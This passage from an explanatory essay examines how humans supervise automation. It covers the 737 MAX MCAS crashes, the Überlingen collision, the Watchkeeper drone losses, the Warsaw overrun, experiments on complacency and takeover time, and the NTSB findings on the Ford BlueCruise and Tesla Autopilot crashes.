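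| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds, in two presses | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

The pull on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds (47 kg), well over the regulatory limit of 75 pounds, but did not raise the nose. Boeing had reasoned that a crew could control an unwanted activation with the column alone. This reasoning was plausible for one activation of 0.6 degrees, but not for several larger ones whose effects added up.

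KNKT lists nine contributing factors without ranking them. They include Boeing's assumptions, reliance on a single sensor, omissions in the manuals, the bad repair and the incomplete log. They also include how the crew handled the aircraft, used the checklist and communicated, areas where training records had shown earlier weaknesses.

It's debatable whether this amounts to an authority mismatch. According to KNKT, the crew could have recovered in three ways: by trimming long enough each time, by using the cutout switches, or by not touching the electric trim at all, since MCAS repeated only after a reset. They had the power to save the aircraft but did not know how to use it. The framework's developers have not been consistent, since McDermid's 2023 slides instead list model mismatch, unanticipated risks and inadequate regulatory control for the same accidents. For Lion Air, model mismatch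 fits better, because the software was responding to an impending stall that did not exist and the pilots had no mental model of the software.

### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew were better informed than the Lion Air crew, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the Lion Air crash telling pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3, and the stick shaker started. According to KNKT's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary findings, MCAS commanded nose-down trim four times. The crew countered with electric trim, then moved the switches to cutout as the procedure required, but found that trimming by hand was "not working".

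KNKT's summary does not explain why, but the likely reason is aerodynamic. The hand wheel turns the same mechanism as the motor, using only the pilot's strength. MCAS had tilted the stabiliser's front edge upwards, and the force of the air resisted moving it back down. The pilots were also pulling back to hold the nose up, which raised the elevators. The stabiliser pivots near its rear, so the downward force on the elevators pushed the front edge further up. These loads grow with the square of the airspeed, so at 350 knots they are about double those at 250. The engines were still near take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept gaining speed. To make the wheel easier to turn, the pilots would have had to stop pulling and let the nose drop when the aircraft was already close to the ground.

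Three of the four nose-down commands moved the stabiliser. MCAS can't move it while the switches are at cutout, so the last dive implies that the crew had turned the motor back on, presumably to trim electrically. According to the summary of *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), the crew did not recover from the fourth pitch-down, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off.

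This flight is a much clearer case of authority mismatch because the pilots used the remedy Boeing had prescribed, and it left them with a wheel they could not turn.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian finding of probable cause, which names the repeated MCAS inputs and the false sensor reading. Flightradar24 notes that the finding focuses solely on MCAS. When the Ethiopian bureau left American comments out of its final report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself. The board accepted that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted the finding to add that a crew who followed existing procedures could have recovered. France's investigation bureau took a similar view. The heading of BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par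 Ethiopian Airlines* lists inappropriate crew actions between the damaged sensor and the activation of MCAS. Aviation Week also criticized the investigation in the title of its article, *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

The NTSB also found that the sensor failed because something, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report omitted the evidence for this. It called the report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had given the information to every operator of the MAX four months before the crash.

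None of these bodies was entirely disinterested. The Ethiopian bureau answered to the transport ministry of a state that owned the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. The evidence supports the critics' view that the report should have examined the crew's actions, especially their control of speed, because speed affected whether they could turn the hand wheel. The critics' case that the procedure would have worked is less convincing. The procedure depended on the pilots slowing the aircraft and trimming it properly before using the switches, while a false stall warning shook the control column, and pilots normally respond to a stall warning by adding speed. If a bird did strike the sensor, relying on a single sensor is even harder to defend, because birds are a common hazard near airports.

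### What the redesign changed

The two crashes led to a worldwide grounding of about 20 months. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS:

- It activates only if both sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- Its total effect stays within a limit that a pilot can always override with the control column.

The first change would have kept MCAS from activating on the faulty readings in both accidents. However, comparing two sensors shows only that one is wrong, not which one, so the system has to shut itself off. The comparison also misses the case in which both sensors are wrong in the same way, which the other two changes cover. The old MCAS could move the stabiliser in stages to its full nose-down limit, and a pilot could stop it only by trimming enough or finding the right switches. With the new design, a pilot can counter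 it by pulling back, which is what both Lion Air crews did first.

Boeing also revised the manuals and the training, but these changes matter less because the new limit protects even a pilot who has forgotten everything about MCAS.

### Überlingen: two conflicting instructions

With the MAX, the remedy was to give the machine less authority. A mid-air collision in 2002 led to the opposite conclusion.

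On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev airliner flying to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 flying to Brussels were on converging paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

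The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their TCAS then issued an instruction to climb, but they continued to follow the controller. The 757's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the planes collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

McDermid and colleagues reproduce the German investigators' findings, which separate immediate causes from systemic ones. The immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS advice. The systemic cause of the manoeuvre was that the international regulations on TCAS, and the national rules and company procedures based on them, were incomplete, not standardised and in places contradictory. The late instruction stemmed from a staffing practice that managers at the Zurich control centre had tolerated for years, in which one controller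 worked alone during quiet night hours while the other rested.

The Tupolev's pilots were physically able to climb or descend, so "authority mismatch" doesn't quite fit. Their problem was that they had two authorities and no clear rule for choosing between them, which none of the eight categories describes exactly. There was also a model mismatch, because TCAS did not automatically send its advice to the controller, so he could not know that his instruction now contradicted it.

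ICAO afterwards made explicit which instruction takes priority. A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction must follow it, even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to direct that aircraft until the conflict is over.

There is a good argument for the rule, even though it places a machine above a trained controller. The two TCAS units coordinate their advice, which works only if both crews follow it, whereas the controller's instruction may reach just one of the aircraft. TCAS also has more recent information about the aircraft's relative positions than a radar screen that refreshes every few seconds. MCAS had neither advantage. It relied on one unchecked sensor, and the pilots could often tell from their other instruments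 that it was wrong. The comparison suggests that authority should go to whichever party has the better information at that moment, and that everyone involved needs to know in advance which party that is.

### Watchkeeper: three pictures of one aircraft

A ground crew supervises the British Army's Watchkeeper drone, but the drone performs some manoeuvres by itself, including abandoning a landing to try again. By the time of the York study, it had been in five accidents, and its rate of loss was far higher than its safety analysis had predicted.

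McDermid and colleagues studied the accident reports and spoke to the manufacturers. They describe how what the designers intended the drone to do, what the crew thought it was doing, and what it actually did had come to differ. The safety analysis had relied on the designers' view of the drone, which was a poor guide to how it behaved in real conditions. The crews learned the same errors from their training and documents.

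The fifth accident, in Wales in 2018, shows how software and an operator can act on conflicting pictures of the situation within a few seconds. The drone touched down further along the runway than intended, and its software did not register the contact in time, so it began to go around. The operator saw it running onto the grass and cut the engine, which would have been reasonable if the drone had still been on the ground. By then it was climbing again, and it came down in a tree and was destroyed.

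More information would not necessarily have helped. The Defence Safety Authority, which investigates British military accidents, examined the fourth crash and looked for themes across all five. McDermid and colleagues' summary of its report describes three themes. The first was an incomplete understanding of the whole system and how its parts fitted together. The second was the workload of crews and engineers. The drone produced so many warnings, cautions and advisory messages that crews interpreted them from shared memory instead of looking them up. Each message may have been justified, but together they made it harder to see what the aircraft was doing. The third was the need to collect and analyse data better, which might have shown earlier that the drone was not behaving as its designers expected.

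The three-part model is the York team's own abstraction from several accidents, and it does not show how much each gap contributed to any one of them. The high loss rate is firmer evidence because the manufacturer made its prediction before the crashes, which then contradicted it.

### Warsaw: the aircraft that had not landed

The Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people, had a narrower fault in how its software determined whether it had landed. An airliner must not deploy its ground spoilers, the panels that destroy the wing's lift after landing, while it is still flying. The A320's software therefore allowed them to deploy only after detecting either weight on both main landing-gear legs or fast-spinning wheels.

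The pilots expected a crosswind and put one wheel down first, which is a normal technique. The runway was wet, so the tyres slid over the water without spinning up properly. For about ten seconds, neither condition held. The software worked as its designers had specified, but they had not allowed for a gentle, tilted touchdown on standing water.

Unlike the Lion Air crew, the pilots at Warsaw understood their situation. They knew they were on the ground, but the software classified the aircraft as airborne, and the cockpit had no control to override that classification.

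## Experiments on people supervising automation

Boeing assumed that a trained crew would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within three seconds. The maker of a partly automated car relies on ordinary drivers in much the same way, although they have no simulator training and may not have had to intervene for months. Psychologists were studying this kind of job decades before either product existed. They found that people do it badly, for several reasons that are easy to confuse:

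- **Vigilance decline:** people get worse at spotting a rare event the longer they watch for it.
- **Automation complacency:** people check a machine less once they have come to expect it to work.
- **Lost situation awareness:** someone who has not been controlling a process doesn't know its present state well enough to judge what will happen next.
- **Fading manual skill:** people lose skills that they don't practise.
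- **Takeover time:** even an alert and skilled person needs time to look, understand and act.

These problems need different remedies, because a loud alarm may help a driver who is looking at a phone but not a pilot who has forgotten how to trim the aircraft by hand.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic paper on this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. It argues that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include noticing that the automation has failed and taking over from it.

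Taking over from automation requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Unused skills decay, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Something has probably also gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, which makes the job harder than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. She inferred this from what psychologists knew about skill and memory, and her paper reports no test of it.

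An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over within seconds can act only on minimal information.

Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but this leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Cars that check for a hand on the steering wheel have the same problem, because a driver can keep a hand there while thinking about something else.

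If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The paper's remedies depend on how quickly a failure must be handled. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Partly automated cars don't meet this standard when they leave a sudden hazard to the driver. Bainbridge's last irony is that the systems that fail least may need the most investment in training. This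 also applies to partly automated cars, yet their buyers are not required to have any special training.

Later evidence fits the half-hour limit fairly well. Lifeguard research described by the University of Chichester found that detection deteriorated after 10 to 30 minutes at every level of experience, although experienced lifeguards still did better than novices. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* surveyed safety operators in robotaxis, and 43.8% said they felt bored and tired after an hour. The inattentive operator in Uber's fatal crash at Tempe had the same job. The survey did not measure how many hazards operators missed.

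These limits do not justify removing people altogether. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits Bainbridge and argues that engineers treat human variability as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. The crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed, for example, applied a procedure to a fault that did not quite match the one the procedure described.

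### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

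For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse at catching malfunctions that the routine missed.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Boredom is a poor explanation for this, since people with nothing else to do should have performed worst. The effect seems to depend on competition for attention, with people neglecting a predictable machine in favor of tasks that obviously need doing.

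The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and the constant group included people working with a poor machine as well as a good one. The result suggests making automation unpredictable, but no manufacturer could sell such a system. Bainbridge had already warned against adding artificial failures, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

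Suppose a driver using partial automation glances at the road for an instant every ten seconds. If each hazard is visible for three seconds before it is too late to brake, she will catch about three in ten. If the car mishandles a hazard only once a year, her habit will seem to work for a long time. Calling her complacent after a crash adds little to the fact that she was not looking. To call her checking inadequate, an investigator needs a standard for how often she should have looked. The official standard for partial automation is that drivers watch the road all the time, which Bainbridge thought nobody could manage for long when little happens.

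*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) makes a broader criticism of terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness". It repeats the researcher John Flach's complaint that these explanations are circular. People are said to lose awareness because they are complacent, and their loss of awareness is then taken as proof that they were complacent. To Dekker, "loss of situation awareness" means only that we now know more about the situation than the people in it did. This matters outside psychology because investigators and courts use such terms to accuse people.

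*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, argues that he had tacitly adopted only one approach to situation awareness. It defends the concept but argues that the system as a whole loses situation awareness, rather than the people in it. It would be odd, for instance, to blame the Überlingen controller's ignorance of the TCAS instructions on a lapse in attention.

Dekker's criticism is strong against accident reports but weaker against the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues set the automation's reliability themselves and then counted missed failures, so their evidence was not circular. In their experiment, "complacency" names a measured effect, although the results don't show that participants were careless or overconfident. Calling someone complacent in an accident report requires separate evidence of how that person had been checking the machine, such as video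 of where a driver was looking.

### How long a takeover takes

At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, so vigilance matters less and the time needed to return to driving matters more. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis here, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Takeover time was the time from a request or a critical event to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button.

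The studies supplied 520 mean takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds. At 113 km/h a car travels about 85 metres in that time. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, however, so the average says little about any particular situation. Comparing conditions within the same study is more informative:

| Condition compared | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand, against not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
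| Long time budget, against a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Takeover request, against none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Audible request, against a visual one (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no task (five or fewer studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |

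The time budget is the time available before the car reaches its limit. Drivers take over more slowly when the budget is longer, so takeover time partly measures how long people choose to take rather than how long they need. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, participants waited almost 20 seconds on average. In another, participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took an average of 0.87 seconds.

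A fast response isn't necessarily a good one either. A study of this kind would have recorded the Lion Air captain's first pull on the control column as a quick takeover. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This association doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes, since an emergency can produce both. The two reviews disagree about urgency. Zhang and colleagues found that urgent situations shortened takeovers, while the newer review associates urgent requests with longer ones.

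Averages also hide the drivers who are slow to take over, who matter most for safety. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation by two of the researchers behind the 129-study analysis, points out that collisions are outliers in the distribution and that the analysis did not measure takeover quality. Some of the variation comes from differences between drivers. *Highly automated driving* identifies working memory as the key determinant of a successful takeover, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a simulator experiment with 32 people, found that doing varied tasks and switching often between them also affected takeover performance. Many experiments assign a single task, which is probably not how most people would spend a long motorway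 journey.

There is therefore no single answer to how much warning a driver needs. One earlier review considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate. *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, a recent simulator study of hands-off Level 2 driving, treated five seconds as enough and three as critical, but its drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

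*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed time budget for taking back control suits every driver and situation. It proposes that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

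That could work for a limit the car can detect in advance, such as the end of a mapped motorway. It can't help if the car doesn't detect its own mistake, like the invented car that followed a faded line towards a junction. Takeover research covers this case much less. Only 34 of Zhang and colleagues' 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request, and only 62 concerned Level 2 systems. They also excluded experiments in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, as some partly automated cars require.

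### One person watching several vehicles

If a car needs no driver on board, its operator may want one remote employee to supervise many cars. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* reports that some commercial models propose more than 30 vehicles per person. The review argues that remote supervision is a fundamentally different task from supervising inside the car, with communication delays, divided attention and less chance to intervene in time.

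Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested smaller numbers of vehicles. In 15-minute trials, 24 people watched simulated vehicles driving around a model of Coventry, with three, five, seven or nine on the screen. They had to identify vehicles that were stuck or had stopped driving themselves, and hand each one to a separate remote driver. Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could cope with nine for a while without a significant loss of performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help that the vehicles didn't need.

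The result challenges the assumption that people always supervise better with fewer vehicles, but it applies only to the narrow task of spotting vehicles that have already stopped. The experiment did not test the much harder task of noticing that one of seven moving cars is about to hit a pedestrian. Participants also did not have to resolve the problems they found. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, raises the question of how many extra staff an operation needs once one vehicle requires someone's full attention.

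*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second analysis of the same experiment, shows how much supervisors relied on the vehicles' messages. Each vehicle displayed a short message explaining why it had stopped. Participants intervened in 92% of cases where the message included a request for help, and left the vehicle alone in 94% of cases where it did not. Much of this was sensible, since most stops were routine. But a supervisor who follows the message adds little protection when the vehicle's assessment of its situation is wrong.

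An amber border normally appeared after a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds, and the researchers had also expected it to help people notice problems. But people intervened more often when the border failed to appear, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell think the amber signal reassured them that the vehicle was aware of the delay. Alternatively, participants may have learned that green meant "not stopped", so a green border around a stationary vehicle looked like a fault. Either way, the amber border discouraged some interventions that the researchers wanted.

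Other kinds of signal may work better. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, improved situation awareness without adding to workload when people monitored ground and air vehicles for hazards. However, the experiment measured awareness with a rating scale, so participants may have felt more aware of hazards without detecting more of them.

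### What laboratories cannot show

Experimenters need frequent failures to have something to measure. Bogg and Birrell gave each vehicle a problem about once every ten minutes, so a person watching seven vehicles faced one roughly every 86 seconds. If real vehicles needed help once every ten hours, the same person would wait about 86 minutes between problems, which is longer than all four trials combined. A fleet size that keeps people usefully busy in the laboratory could leave them with almost nothing to do in real operations.

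In the takeover studies, participants responded one second faster to the second failure than to the first, whether it came in the same session or the next. Drivers on the road may go months between failures, so a participant's first response is the better guide to how they would react. Even then, the participant has probably guessed that the experimenter has planned something. A session of an hour or two also can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months of owning a car that handles the same commute every day.

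Being watched probably makes participants more attentive. Using a simulator could make them less attentive, since nobody gets hurt if they react slowly. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the mostly simulated studies. Those drivers were probably professional testers who expected failures, and if so, their average is a poor guide to how quickly someone driving home from work would take over.

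## Tesla and Ford crashes under partial automation

The driver of a partly automated car has much the same job as the people in those experiments, except that a missed failure can kill someone. The manufacturer tells the driver to watch the road at all times, but the system's main attraction is that it gives the driver less to do. In early 2024, two drivers of Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour (113 km/h), eight days apart. Both were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the last seconds before the crashes in detail, using the cars' records of where their drivers were looking.

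### San Antonio: a driver the car rated as attentive

On the evening of 24 February the first driver was going home to Houston and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of the motorway, probably with some of its lights on. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford saw it and changed lanes. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing its driver.

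A camera on the Ford's steering column tracked the driver's eyes. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the navigation screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

It did so because its timer triggered an alert only after the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road normally reset it. A driver could look away for almost five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without getting an alert, while watching the road only about 4% of the time.

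The software had detected this driver looking away and alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. By the second alert, the Honda was in view about 270 metres ahead. He must have looked up, because the alerts did not escalate, but he then went back to the screen. The NTSB estimates that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. An earlier alert might have helped, but he had already shown that he could keep the alerts from escalating without taking in what was in front of him.

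### Philadelphia: alcohol, a phone and 27 mph over the limit

At 3.16 am on 3 March, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles and hit the barriers. Moments later, while the Prius driver was standing on the road and the Elantra driver was getting out, the second Ford crashed at 72 mph (116 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Both men died.

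The NTSB used a hospital test to estimate that, at the time of the crash, the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, but the test could not show how recently. Ford had not designed the eye-tracking system to detect impairment or drowsiness.

The software recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds. A photograph the system took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the software classified him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot see what lies between the driver's eyes and the road.

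The test proves she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Her phone records show no call or message at that moment, and investigators never got access to the phone. A driver that drunk might also have stared at the Elantra without reacting. The NTSB treats phone use as likely and alcohol as the first cause, which seems fair.

She might therefore have crashed in an ordinary car. The speed is the easiest part of the crash to blame on Ford's design. The Mach-E has an optional function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to them, but BlueCruise also worked without it. The car did not record whether the function was on. It was presumably off, because it allows at most 20 mph over the limit and she was driving 27 mph over. Even with the function on, its loosest setting would have allowed 65 mph in a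 45 mph work zone. BlueCruise also did not slow down or require more attention from the driver because of the roadworks.

The curve of the road gave a driver travelling at 71 mph about 5 seconds' view of the Elantra, assuming no other car blocked it, compared with 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. The approaching car's automatic emergency braking was also much more likely to work at 45 mph, which was within the range of speeds that testing organisations had tried.

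### Why neither car braked

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking hard by mistake endangers whoever is behind.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such cut-off, but it brakes only when the combined radar and camera data reach the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level. In San Antonio the module that stores this information failed to record the crash. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current system of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

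Ford's hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). By Ford's own account, then, the only reliable protection against hitting a stopped car at night in a Mach-E going between 65 and 80 mph was the driver, whom the system allowed to take both hands off the wheel. The owner's manual warned that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system and that emergency braking may work less well at night, but it did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

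A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will narrow this gap. Emergency braking will have to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least begin to brake at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that under this standard, a car travelling at 74 mph could hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. One study it cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

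### Probable causes and the recommendations to Ford

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted, probably by the navigation system, and failed to respond. The Honda's position in the lane contributed, as did the car's inability to detect the Honda. The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was that the driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by a phone, again with overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-control function properly with BlueCruise.

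Driver monitoring appears in neither statement, although the board's findings criticise it at length. The press release, NTSB (2026), likewise has "automation overreliance" in its heading, although in it the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called for stronger standards and better oversight. A reader who stops at the probable cause will therefore learn mostly about two careless drivers, which is the problem the pilots' federation complains about.

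The board recommended that Ford change its driver monitoring to add up repeated short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also recommended that Ford make BlueCruise work only with emergency braking switched on and limit how far above the speed limit the car will cruise. Drivers could switch emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had. Both recommendations concern new vehicles, so they would not change cars already on the road.

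Better monitoring is technically possible. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, already requires most of these features for its top marks:

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's current criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
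| Phone held on the upper part of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

It is less clear that these criteria would have prevented the San Antonio crash. With a three-second limit, the last long-glance alert would have come at least two seconds earlier. The rule on repeated glances might have triggered only just before impact, depending on how long the driver looked up after the second alert. The car did not record that time.

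### Three Tesla crashes and the recommendations that followed

The board had been making similar points since its first fatal case. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, drove under a lorry crossing a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without crossing traffic, but nothing stopped drivers from using it elsewhere. The system monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the journey and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total.

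In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane at Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver had been playing a game on his phone. A year later, at Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 went under a crossing lorry in almost the same way as the car at Williston. Tesla had not designed the system for either road. All three drivers died. In each case the board cited the driver's overreliance on automation and named Tesla's design as a contributing factor because it allowed drivers to disengage from driving.

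After the Williston crash, the board recommended that the six manufacturers then selling such systems use technical safeguards to confine each system to the conditions it was designed for, and find a better way to tell whether the driver was engaged. The Delray Beach crash happened less than two years later. In 2020 Sumwalt, then the board's chair, said that five of the six companies had responded and that Tesla had not. The board repeated the recommendation on driver engagement that year. It now rates five companies' responses as acceptable and one company's as unacceptable, though the 2026 report does not name that company.

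Also in 2020, the board asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to then make them compulsory. SAE International never replied. NHTSA did research, which the board accepted as progress, but the US still has no standard. In 2026 the board closed these requests and instead asked NHTSA to require effective monitoring in every new car with partial automation. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

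Ford was not among the six manufacturers the board advised in 2017, because it did not yet sell such a system. When it did, it largely followed that advice. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on mapped motorways, and a camera watches the driver's eyes. The hands-on mode works on most roads with clear lane markings. The two 2024 crashes both happened on approved roads with the camera working. They show that a manufacturer can adopt both of the 2017 measures and still leave the driver free to stop watching. They do not show that the safeguards were useless, since nobody knows how many crashes they have prevented.

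### The Autopilot defect investigation

NHTSA began its own investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier incidents. When it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside about half, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be irrelevant. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

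- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. These crashes killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. It concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

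In December 2023 Tesla had recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, to add more prominent warnings and stricter checks through a software update. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it, which made it a weak safeguard against inattention.

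### Investigations of Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise

Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets and traffic lights, but the driver must still watch the road. NHTSA has been pursuing three lines of inquiry into it.

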